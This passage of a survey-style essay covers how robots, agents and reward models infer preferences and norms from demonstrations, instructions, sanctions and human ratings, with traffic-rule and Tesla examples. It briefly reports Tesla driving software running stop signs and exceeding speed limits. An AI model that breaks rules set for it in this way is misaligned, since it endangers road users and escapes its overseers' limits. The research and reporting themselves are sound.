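The simulated tests used five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and whether the mug was upright. A preference could treat each feature as good, bad or irrelevant, which gives 242 preferences after excluding the one in which every feature is irrelevant. The program trained on 40 of them, then received some further training on 30 others. The researchers scored it by how often it picked the better of two new paths.

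The penalty reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Fu and colleagues' approach needed up to 4.7 times as many to reach comparable accuracy. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero needed up to 33 percent more than the penalty did, and it performed poorly when the masks came from a language model instead of from the true preference.

The test of vague instructions was simpler. It used six preferences, each to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The instructions left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"), and the language model recovered the full instruction 76.4 percent of the time. A random guess would be right a third of the time when the object was missing and half the time when the relation was missing, or about 42 percent overall if both kinds were equally common. The researchers counted an answer as correct if any of the model's suggestions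 was right, but the model averaged only 1.12 suggestions, so this rule can't have helped much.

They also compared the masks that the language model produced from vague, clarified and clear instructions. *Precision* is the share of the numbers marked relevant that really are relevant, *recall* is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask includes, and F1 combines the two:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
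|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

When the instruction was vague, nearly half of the numbers the language model marked as relevant were irrelevant. Clarifying the instruction reduced that share to about a fifth. Recall fell slightly, by little more than its margin of error.

On new preferences, the full method with clarified instructions picked the better path 21.4 percent more often than Fu and colleagues' approach did with vague ones. The two differ in both instructions and training method, so clarification accounts for only part of the gain. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which a robot in someone's home could not identify without knowing the right answers.

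### Tests on a real arm

Two experts guided the real robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward function to pick the best of a set of test paths and measured its *regret*, the true reward lost by not picking the best path. Average regret was 44.8 percent lower than with Fu and colleagues' approach when a language model made the masks, and 59.4 percent lower when the masks came from the true preference, so more accurate masks would still help.

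The project page for *Masked IRL* gives the example instruction "Stay close to the table surface and away from the human's face." The older approach often failed to do both at once, while the new one kept the mug low, upright and at a safe distance.

### Teachers who are vague or make mistakes

A program wrote the vague instructions in the simulated test by leaving out one piece at a time, but people leave out more. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked 50 people to watch 15 tasks and write instructions for another person. As tasks grew from one action to three or more, the instructions grew only from 9.1 words to 15.8, and the share of necessary actions, objects and destinations that people mentioned fell from 95 to 74 percent.

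Xu and Wu then gave instructions of varying completeness to robot-control programs that turn camera images and words into movement. The best program succeeded in 38.0 percent of attempts when the instructions named everything. It succeeded in 35.2 percent when it had to work out from the scene which object the words described, and in 26.9 percent when the instructions left out the objects and destinations. These programs had no demonstration from the user to supply the missing details.

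A demonstration can also be misleading. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, had 15 people correct a simulated self-driving car by steering and speaking at the same time. For each feature, such as distance from traffic cones, the program updates its estimate of how much the person cares:

new estimate = old estimate + [σ² · (change from steering) + (change from words)] / (Λσ² + 1)

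Here σ² is the program's uncertainty about what the words imply, and Λ is how firmly it holds the old estimate. Suppose Λ is 1, the words imply a change of +1, and the steering implies a change of −1. If σ² is 0.25, the estimate rises by 0.6. If σ² is 4, it falls by 0.6.

One participant said "stay away" while mistakenly moving towards the obstacle, and the program did not learn the wrong lesson. The researchers could call this a mistake because they had shown participants the driving they were supposed to teach. The formula also treats the disagreement between words and movement as noise. It assumes that the language model's reading of the words is right on average, so it would give a clear but insincere instruction as much weight as a sincere one.

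Combining words and steering worked better for these participants than either alone. In simulation, words alone had done about as well as the combination, because the simulated instructions named the relevant feature. The participants said things like "move to the right lane", which did not directly correspond to anything the program measured.

Teachers can also forget about something they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model a path's probability as

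P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(path))

where φᵢ measures a feature of the path, θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention the teacher pays to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the paths. A teacher who cares a lot about the laptop but pays it no attention therefore moves the arm just like one who doesn't care.

Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names the one it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, learned rewards improved when the robot named the feature, and got slightly worse when it gave no guidance or only showed what it had learned so far. Much of the benefit came from information about what the person was now attending to. When the researchers gave the program this information in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Participants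 also knew from the start that all four features mattered, so the study did not test whether a question can distinguish someone who forgot a feature from someone who doesn't care about it.

### What the words identified

In Hwang and colleagues' tests, the words identified which features mattered, so the robot could learn from fewer demonstrations. It is less certain how broadly the lesson applies. A teacher who keeps coffee away from a laptop may want the robot to keep all liquids away from all electronics. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) have a language model infer such broader aims by comparing demonstrations with ordinary paths. The model relies on common sense about what people usually want. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which uses a similar method to interpret spoken or typed corrections, reports that this works for widely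 shared preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

The tests were also set up so that the instructions could be trusted. In simulation, the instructions came from the true preference, with parts removed to test vagueness. On the real arm, the experts demonstrated preferences they had been given. Nobody had a reason to ask for something they didn't want or to break the rule they had just stated. The results therefore show how much honest instructions can add to demonstrations, but they provide no evidence about whether a speaker is honest.

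The method also can't determine why a teacher wants the robot to avoid the laptop. Suppose an office forbids drinks near computers. One employee respects the rule, while another follows it only because the manager is watching. Both guide the arm around the laptop and say "Stay away from the laptop", so the robot learns the same reward function from both. To distinguish them, the robot would need demonstrations with and without the manager present, and a twentieth number recording whether the manager was there. But neither employee mentions the manager, so the language model would probably mark that number as irrelevant. The penalty would then train the reward function not to depend on the manager's presence, the only fact that could distinguish the two employees.

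## Traffic rules that drivers endorse and break

The people who taught the robot arm demonstrated the same preferences that they put into words, but what drivers do often differs from what they say. Speed limits and stop signs are written norms that almost every driver knows. Unlike the red light on a screen, they have a practical purpose. Most drivers expect disapproval for breaking them, and many break them anyway.

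### What drivers say and what they admit

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, surveys drivers every year. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports the latest results, from 2,699 people who had driven in the previous 30 days. The answers are weighted to represent the country.

| | 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | Driving through a light that had just turned red |
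|---|---|---|---|
| People important to me would disapprove | 83% | 90% | 95% |
| It is very or extremely dangerous | 48% | 61% | 78% |
| Police are likely to catch someone who does it | 62% | 44% | 49% |
| I did it in the past 30 days | 48% | 37% | 28% |

The first and last rows add up to 131 percent (83 plus 48), so at least 31 percent of drivers must be counted in both. These drivers had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway even though they believed people important to them would disapprove. For red lights, the minimum is 23 percent.

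The question about disapproval measures the social norm, and drivers' own views seem milder. Only about half thought speeding on a freeway was very dangerous, and only 47 percent supported cameras that would automatically fine people for driving more than 10 mph over the limit on residential streets. Some may object to cameras for other reasons. The survey also did not cover smaller excesses, such as 5 mph over the limit, which drivers may hardly regard as violations.

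These rates come from what drivers admitted, not from measured speeds. Zhang and Steinbach warn that people may underreport conduct that others disapprove of, so the true rates of violation could be higher.

The question about stop signs was only about other drivers. Forty-seven percent of respondents said drivers in their neighbourhood always or almost always come to a complete stop. Another 35 percent said drivers sometimes do, and 18 percent said they hardly ever or never do.

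### What a violation shows

A driver who rolls through a stop sign may want to save a few seconds. Another may be following a local norm that tolerates rolling stops. A third may respect the rule but think it serves no purpose at an empty junction. All three roll through when nobody is there and stop for an approaching lorry, since none of them wants a crash.

An observer could tell these drivers apart only by seeing them in other situations. The driver who follows the local norm should begin to stop fully after moving to a town where everyone else does. The driver who thinks about the rule's purpose should slow down near children even when speeding carries little risk for the driver, and should not mind when strangers roll through an empty junction. A purely self-interested driver would have no reason to stop fully in the new town or to slow down near the children.

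The survey offers some evidence about each explanation. Drivers who thought risky driving was common in their neighbourhood were more likely to have repeatedly driven 15 mph over the limit on freeways or run red lights. They may have been following a local norm. But people who speed may also tell themselves that everyone does, like the players in the die game who knew they could profit from lying and concluded that most others had lied.

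Drivers also seem to consider what a limit is for. About half of the respondents said their neighbours always or almost always drive too fast on residential roads, yet 55 percent said their neighbours always or almost always obey the limit in school zones. Concern for children would explain this, although drivers may also expect more police near schools.

Speeding on a freeway was the most common of the three offences in the table, even though drivers thought it the most likely to get someone caught. Fear of the police therefore does not explain which rules people break most. The rates of violation follow the ratings of danger and disapproval more closely, but three offences are too few to establish a pattern, and people may be less willing to admit to the offences that others condemn most.

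### A rolling stop written into software

An observer can only guess what exception a human driver has in mind. The engineers at Tesla wrote theirs down. In October 2020, the company added a "rolling stop" function to cars that were testing its Full Self-Driving software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists seven conditions for using it:

- The driver had enabled the function.
- The car was approaching a junction where every road had a stop sign.
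- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was good enough.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If all seven held, the car could pass the stop sign at up to 5.6 mph. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

Most of these conditions concern whether the car could hit anyone, so the function treats stopping as unnecessary when it would protect no one. The conditions do not show why Tesla offered the function. Its engineers may have thought the exception was sensible or wanted to please customers who drive that way.

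Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update, despite the seven conditions on its use. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused. NHTSA acknowledged the recall and gave the general reason that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

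In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into other traffic violations, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. It had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws with the software engaged, including by running red lights and driving against traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December the agency was looking into 62 complaints, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). Tesla has argued that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

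Few people deliberately drive on the wrong side of the road, so software is unlikely to have learned this by copying them. These cases look more like mistakes. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked about both possibilities: whether the software accurately detects signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it responds to them appropriately. In Armstrong's terms, a car that fails to detect a red light has a faulty planner, while one that correctly detects a speed limit and exceeds it may be pursuing the goals its designers gave it.

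Speeding is a more likely case of copying. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* that the software exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where a Belgian road-safety group tested it around Brussels. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether to grant a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes. The review does not establish that the allegation is true.

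A driver's wishes are also harder to infer when software shares the driving. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* describes a driver whom police stopped in August 2026 for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. He blamed the software, and the police replied that he was still legally responsible. A month earlier, Tesla had removed a setting that let drivers cap how far the car could exceed the limit. That setting had worked like a stated norm by recording how much speeding a driver would accept, so without it the car's speed reveals less about what the driver wants.

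### Inferring norms from conduct that costs something

Someone who comes to a full stop at an empty junction loses a few seconds for no obvious benefit. A newcomer who sees this could reasonably suspect a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan turned this reasoning into a method for artificial agents. They started from a *Markov game*, a model in which several agents act in a shared world and their acts change the situation for everyone. They then gave each agent a private reward and a cost for breaking norms that it believes the group shares:

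R′ = R − Σ P(v) · C(v) · v(h)

R is the private reward, and the sum runs over all the norms the group might have. P(v) is the probability the agent assigns to norm v, C(v) is the cost to the agent of breaking it, and v(h) is 1 if the agent's conduct h breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this a *norm-augmented Markov game*.

Suppose that a driver who rolls through a stop sign saves time worth 1 unit but loses 3 units if doing so breaks a norm of stopping. A driver who thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the norm exists expects to lose 1.5 units from breaking it, which is more than the time is worth, so stopping is better. Rolling through would be better if the probability were below one third.

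An agent learns a norm by reversing this calculation. It applies Bayes' rule to each possible norm separately, using the usual exponential model of choice with a penalty for any violation.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world where agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One norm forbade taking apples from another agent's land, and another required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when it got dirty. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms.

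By the end, the newcomer had learned 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the others overlapped with real ones, and some came from coincidences. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55 percent dirty, and the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when it was that dirty. Someone who watched a road with constant traffic jams might similarly conclude that the speed limit was 20 mph.

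The newcomer also missed a real norm that was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples, but had to chase the cleaners to do it. After 300 steps the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, because it often took a failure to pay as a sign that the norm didn't exist.

### Adding the written rule

The newcomer in this experiment had no written rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could use written or spoken rules to set a learner's starting probabilities. A driver who has read the highway code would then start with a high probability that people in a new town stop at stop signs.

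In the stop-sign example, rolling through is worth 1 without the norm and 1 − 3 = −2 with it, while stopping is worth 0 either way. The exponential model then gives these probabilities:

| | If the norm exists | If it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver stops | 0.88 | 0.27 | 3.28 |
| Driver rolls through | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Now compare a newcomer who has read the rule and starts at 0.95 with one who hasn't and starts at 0.05:

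| What the newcomer sees | Has not read the rule | Has read the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Three drivers stop | 0.65 | 0.998 |
| One driver rolls through | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Two drivers roll through | 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Three drivers roll through | Less than 0.001 | 0.08 |

The written rule initially makes the second newcomer much more confident that there is a norm, but three violations are enough to cancel this effect. In the long run, the newcomers' initial beliefs hardly matter. If fewer than about 60 percent of drivers stop, both will eventually conclude that there is no norm.

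This conclusion is about the enacted norm, since Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a group as having a norm only if its members seldom break it. The sign is still there after three drivers ignore it, and the drivers may still disapprove of rolling through, as most people surveyed disapproved of speeding.

To judge whether people accept the rule, an observer needs a model in which people can accept it and still break it. Suppose that even where people share the norm, half of all drivers ignore it. The probability that a driver rolls through is then (0.12 + 0.73) / 2, or about 0.43, compared with 0.73 where there is no norm. Three violations now lower the second newcomer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.79, whereas they would lower it to 0.08 if the newcomer assumed that no drivers ignore the norm.

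A learner can discover a norm such as "stop unless the junction is empty" only if that norm is on its list of candidate norms. If the only candidate is "always stop", every rolling stop at an empty junction counts as evidence against that norm.

A written rule could also help a norm survive when people seldom act on it. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced older agents with newcomers who learned only by watching. The groups preserved a ban on taking too many apples even when each agent lived for just 50 steps, but they lost obligations such as cleaning the river even when agents lived for 600. Agents had fewer chances to fulfil obligations, and they often abandoned one halfway because they were unsure of the norms and kept changing which ones to follow. Newcomers who could read the obligations would have started with more confidence in them.

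### Language models that learn from sanctions

Researchers can compare how well a language model follows a rule it is told with how well it follows one it must learn from experience. In NormGym, the simulated community with hidden and arbitrary norms, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its goals without a violation in 44.0 percent of tests when it had to learn the norm, and in 90.7 percent when Li and colleagues told it the norm. Most of its difficulty was therefore in learning the norm rather than following it.

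The models improved mainly during the first 50 of 200 steps. After that they kept breaking norms and incurring sanctions, but their beliefs hardly became more accurate. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other social groups. It saw other agents break this supposed norm 173 times without a sanction, but revised its belief only after it incurred a sanction itself. Every real violation in NormGym draws a sanction, so seeing one such move go unsanctioned should have been enough to reject the belief.

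Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. The training raised its success rate on new but similar norms from 0 to 13.7 percent, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

Real communities often punish people without explaining what they did wrong. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with a small language model that joins two others to discuss difficult exam questions. The two established members share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they answer "No response." Learning the norm benefits the newcomer because the others' reasoning helps it answer correctly.

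Giving the newcomer a record of the last ten discussions was not enough. The newcomer did better when a second model worked out the norm and edited the newcomer's messages, though success varied greatly with the type of norm and the model.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established members personal habits that the group did not enforce. The newcomers copied these along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. In a final test, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and added long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying. With the strongest editing model, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half.

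NormGym's result was more encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an irrelevant habit for the norm, even when Li and colleagues gave that habit to all the other agents. However, they tested this only with eight norms that the model had already mastered, and NormGym marks each violator with a red cross. By contrast, a newcomer that receives "No response" can't tell from it which part of its message was wrong.

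Many drivers roll through stop signs and few get a ticket for it, so a program that learned only from what drivers do and what they are punished for could easily conclude that rolling through is allowed. It would need the written rule to learn otherwise.

### When words and conduct conflict

Drivers who praise the speed limit but regularly exceed it give conflicting evidence about what they want. Developers of language models face a similar conflict when human raters depart from written guidelines. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies how a machine should combine such evidence. In its example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. She may have asked for toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

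The standard method is to multiply the likelihoods, as in the formula for combining an act with an utterance. This works if the observer has a correct model of how Alice speaks and how she chooses. If either model is wrong, the result can be absurd. Suppose that Alice might want toast, cake or pasta, and that the observer starts by thinking these equally likely:

| What Alice wants | Probability of her words | Probability of her choices | Product | Resulting probability |
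|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.58 |

The observer concludes that Alice probably wants pasta, although she has neither asked for it nor chosen it. Each model gives almost no probability to the other's top option, while both give pasta a low but larger probability, so pasta comes out as the most likely overall.

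A better model would resolve the conflict. If one in ten people who want cake would ask for toast to impress their friends, the probability of her asking for toast when she wants cake goes from 0.001 to 0.1, and the probability that she wants cake rises to 0.96. If instead one in ten people who want toast would give in and choose cake, the probability that she wants toast rises to 0.96. The observer has to know which model to correct, and can't learn this from the conflict alone.

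Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore propose a method that does not try to decide. Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD, starts with two reward functions, one inferred from Alice's words and one from her choices. It then takes these steps:

1. Pick a random share, such as 70 percent.
2. Simulate a set of actions in which 70 percent come from an agent that pursues the first reward function and the rest from an agent that pursues the second.
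3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that would produce this mixture.
4. Repeat with other shares to get a whole range of possible reward functions.

A household robot can use this range to decide what it can safely do now and what to ask about first. If both original reward functions lead to washing dishes with soap, so does every reward function in the range, and the robot can go ahead. If one leads to toast and the other to cake, the robot can make dough, which both require, and then ask Alice which she wants.

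Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that acting on any reward function in the range is on average at least as good for Alice as acting on the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest because, if both originals are badly wrong, the range may contain nothing better.

MIRD also leaves out some reasonable compromises. Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. She can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. The dollars and hours add up to 10 for both the cheapest and the shortest flight, so they average 10 for any mixture of the two. They add up to only 7 for the $2 flight, so no mixture is equivalent to always taking it. MIRD therefore excludes the possibility that Alice wants that flight every time, even though it may suit her best.

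Another problem arises when each source is right about some things and wrong about others. In a simulated kitchen, one reward function gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. MIRD predicted that Alice would want cake or toast, so the robot turned the flour into dough. If both scores of 3 were mistakes, she wanted pasta, and the robot had used up the flour it required.

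A variant called MIRD-IF avoids this by considering every combination of the two sources' scores for each food, including the one in which only pasta has any value. The robot then leaves the flour alone until it has more information. This caution makes it less useful when the sources are basically right, because it may fail to act even where both recommend the same thing. The researchers tested both versions only in this small kitchen, where the robot sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough.

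If the driver praises the speed limit but breaks it, MIRD would keep the preferences that the driver's words and conduct share, such as stopping for pedestrians, and leave the preferred speed uncertain. An automated car could then ask the driver how fast to go. But the answer would be another statement, and a driver who praised the limit only to make a good impression would probably praise it again.

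## Written principles and human ratings in the training of language models

Developers of language models also have both written rules and people's choices to learn from. Usually, a rater reads a question and two answers from a model, then picks the better one. The developers may have written down what makes an answer good, but they can't tell from the choice alone whether the rater followed that standard, another, or none.

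### Learning from choices alone

Nobody could rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers train a second program, a *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the usual formula for a question x and two answers, A and B:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

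If answer A scores one unit higher than answer B, the rater should pick A with probability 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Further training on many questions then teaches the language model to give answers that score highly, while a penalty keeps it from changing too much.

This is the exponential model of choice used in reward inference, and it leaves a similar ambiguity. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the predicted choice probabilities. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that a score of −14.5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same question.

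A more serious problem is that the same choice can fit several standards. Suppose answer A is accurate, detailed and complimentary, and cites a source that the rater can check in seconds. Answer B is wrong, brief and blunt. A rater who picks A may value accuracy, length or flattery, or may want to finish quickly. More pairs like this one would not show which. Wang and colleagues give an example from online forums, where the comment with the most votes may be the funniest on one forum and the most correct on another.

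The RM-Bench test measures how often a reward model picks the correct answer from a pair. In its hard pairs, the correct answer is concise and the wrong one has more detail and formatting. One widely used reward model from the chip company NVIDIA picked the correct answer in 92.5 percent of the easy pairs but 43.1 percent of the hard ones, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

### Scoring answers under a written principle

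Some newer reward models receive a written principle along with the question and the answers, much as the robot arm's reward function received an instruction. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built one that can apply principles it was not trained on. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as a preference for clear, concise language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing.

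The training data came from language models that answered each question while trying to follow a given principle. Four other language models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the principle. A program combined these scores into one ranking, keeping only answers whose order at least three of the four judges supported. This produced about 4,000 rankings, equivalent to 173,000 pairs of answers.

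The reward model starts as an ordinary language model with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It reads the principle, the question and all the answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. Training rewards it mostly for agreeing with the judges and penalizes large mistakes more than small ones. If the judges scored three answers 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two is penalized more than swapping the bottom two.

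On the 50 unseen principles, the model ordered 81.9 percent of pairs correctly after training, compared with 71.3 percent before. A version trained and tested without any principles ordered 67.4 percent correctly. Like an ordinary reward model, that version had to infer which standard applied.

The same four judges supplied the rankings for both training and the test, so the test results show that the model learned to apply new principles as those judges would. Two people checked every test ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. Nobody checked the training rankings.

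Wang and colleagues tested the model on 487 pairs that people had labelled for qualities such as clarity and relevance, and it got 73.5 percent right. The test was harder for models that compare answers side by side, because they had to be right with the answers in either order. Even so, an ordinary reward model that never saw the principle got 89.5 percent. It was much larger, but its success also suggests that an answer with one good quality usually has others, so such pairs hardly test whether a model follows the principle.

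### Principles from the raters' own reasons

Yu and colleagues wrote their principles themselves, while Wang and colleagues took theirs from the comments of more than 7,000 raters, who had briefly explained what they liked and disliked about each answer. A language model turned each comment into principles marked yes or no, such as "code readability: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. Three volunteers checked a sample of these principles and, by majority vote, agreed with 88.9 percent of them.

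The researchers then trained a reward model to say whether an answer satisfies a given principle. They compared it with an ordinary reward model trained on choices between the same answers:

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices | 89.2% | 64.2% |
| Trained on principles from raters' comments | 85.5% | 80.5% |

The model trained on principles did slightly worse when style and accuracy favored the same answer, and much better when they conflicted. In the test, the researchers told it which principle to use, such as "accuracy of facts" for general conversation. The principle specified which quality was supposed to count, which the choices alone had left open.

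These principles leave out some of the raters' reasons for their choices. To remove one person's quirks, Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if all three raters of an answer had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and would have removed any standard that only one rater used. A rater who chose an answer because it was the quickest to check is also unlikely to have written that down.

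A principle also has to suit the question. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* found that principles a language model wrote for itself barely improved its scoring. Principles helped more when researchers kept only those that led to correct scores. In one comparison, the filtered principles raised accuracy from 64.0 to 68.0 percent.

The filter in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) needed the correct scores in advance, which a developer with a new question would not have. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a program that judges long pieces of work by AI agents against a written list of criteria and can revise the list as it goes.

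### Working backwards from ratings to principles

Many sets of ratings come without reasons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover principles from the choices alone. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model rates answers under a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts with the ratings and looks for the constitution c that best reproduces them:

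maximize agreement(original ratings, ratings by a language model using c), with at most n principles in c

For each pair of outputs, a language model generates principles that would explain the rater's choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program keeps the principles that reproduce the most choices.

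Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a set of human ratings to check that the result reflected the ratings and not the language model's built-in preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed choices without a constitution, and with 66 percent of choices it had not seen when given a constitution recovered from just 65 pairs.

The method can also uncover standards that no developer would write down. In two large sets of ratings, the principle of selecting the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57 percent of the choices it applied to. Presumably few raters wanted needless length, but longer answers may have contained more of what they did want. Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can fit the ratings even if no rater used it, and that quite different constitutions may fit equally well.

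Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that searching for principles with different methods and different language models produced constitutions that differed in meaning but reproduced the ratings about equally well, though none did so very well. With the original method, a language model using the constitution matched 64.5 percent of new ratings on average, while guessing would match half.

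Even a single constitution does not determine the ratings. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole list of principles with a majority vote in which each principle counted once. The two methods agreed on only 73.4 percent of pairs, and the vote matched 60.7 percent of the human ratings. These averages imply that both methods matched the rater in about 49 percent of pairs and neither did in about 24 percent. In the rest, the outcome depended on how the principles were combined, which the constitution did not specify.

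Language models also varied in how they interpreted each principle. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed in about 73 percent of cases on which answer it favoured. A single model asked twice picked the same answer about 81 percent of the time. Rewriting vague principles increased agreement between the vote and the language model, but did little to make different models interpret a principle the same way.

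### How often raters go against the principles

Buyl and colleagues asked how well human choices fitted a fixed list of 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to write a constitution with input from the public. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one each principle favoured, if either. The pairs came from two public collections of safety ratings, one from the AI company Anthropic (HH) and one from Peking University (PKU).

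Each pair falls into one of three groups. The principles *conflict* if at least two favour different answers, and are *indifferent* if none favours either. Otherwise there is a *consensus*, even if only one principle favours an answer and the other 20 are indifferent.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed on a choice or favored neither option. When they favored neither, the choice was entirely up to the rater. Some conflict was built into the list, because one statement puts the common good above individual preferences and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

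When principles conflicted, the HH raters most often sided with those against conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful and to protecting free speech, though no principle won every time. Buyl and colleagues then counted how often a choice went against a consensus:

| Who chose | HH | PKU |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, overall choice | 28.9% | 14.4% |
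| Human raters, asked only about helpfulness | – | 20.0% |
| Human raters, asked only about safety | – | 14.0% |
| Reward model trained on the ratings (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Buyl and colleagues overstate the case when they call these departures arbitrary, because the raters had never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its raters decide what "harmful" meant, so they had no detailed guidelines to break. The PKU raters who judged helpfulness were told to ignore safety, so some of their departures must have come from following that instruction. GPT-4o's tiny departure rate doesn't show better judgement, because GPT-4o itself had decided what each principle favoured.

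### Error, self-interest or an unstated norm

A rater who goes against a principle may have made a mistake, taken a shortcut, or applied an unwritten standard. The figures from Buyl and colleagues offer some evidence on whether these departures are mistakes. If they were random mistakes, a reward model would have no pattern to learn, and its own departures would match the raters' only by chance.

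The Llama reward model predicted 75.3 percent of all the HH choices. If it did equally well where the principles reached a consensus, it must have gone against the consensus in about 45 percent of the cases where the rater did, compared with 22 percent if its departures were unrelated to the rater's. The raters' departures therefore seem to follow a pattern. The pattern could be an unstated norm, but it could also be a tendency of both raters and model to favour long answers, or a repeated mistake by GPT-4o about what the principles favoured.

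Some departures from written rules are clearly mistakes. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), people and language models read the same written definitions of harmful content. Three language models agreed unanimously on a label more often than three people did, partly because the people filed each conversation under a single category, such as financial harm, when they should have judged every category separately. Because they had misunderstood the task, their labels are little evidence of what they considered harmful. But the language models could share a misreading too, so their unanimity does not prove them right.

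Disagreement between raters is weaker evidence of error. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous questions, incomplete guidelines and different preferences among the other causes of disagreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, can also mislead, because it can be low even when raters agree on most answers. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Suppose two raters each mark 95 percent of answers as acceptable and agree on 92 percent of them. Chance alone would give 90.5 percent agreement, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only 0.16. *SpecEval* (2025), in which paid raters judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, attributes its low kappas to this effect.

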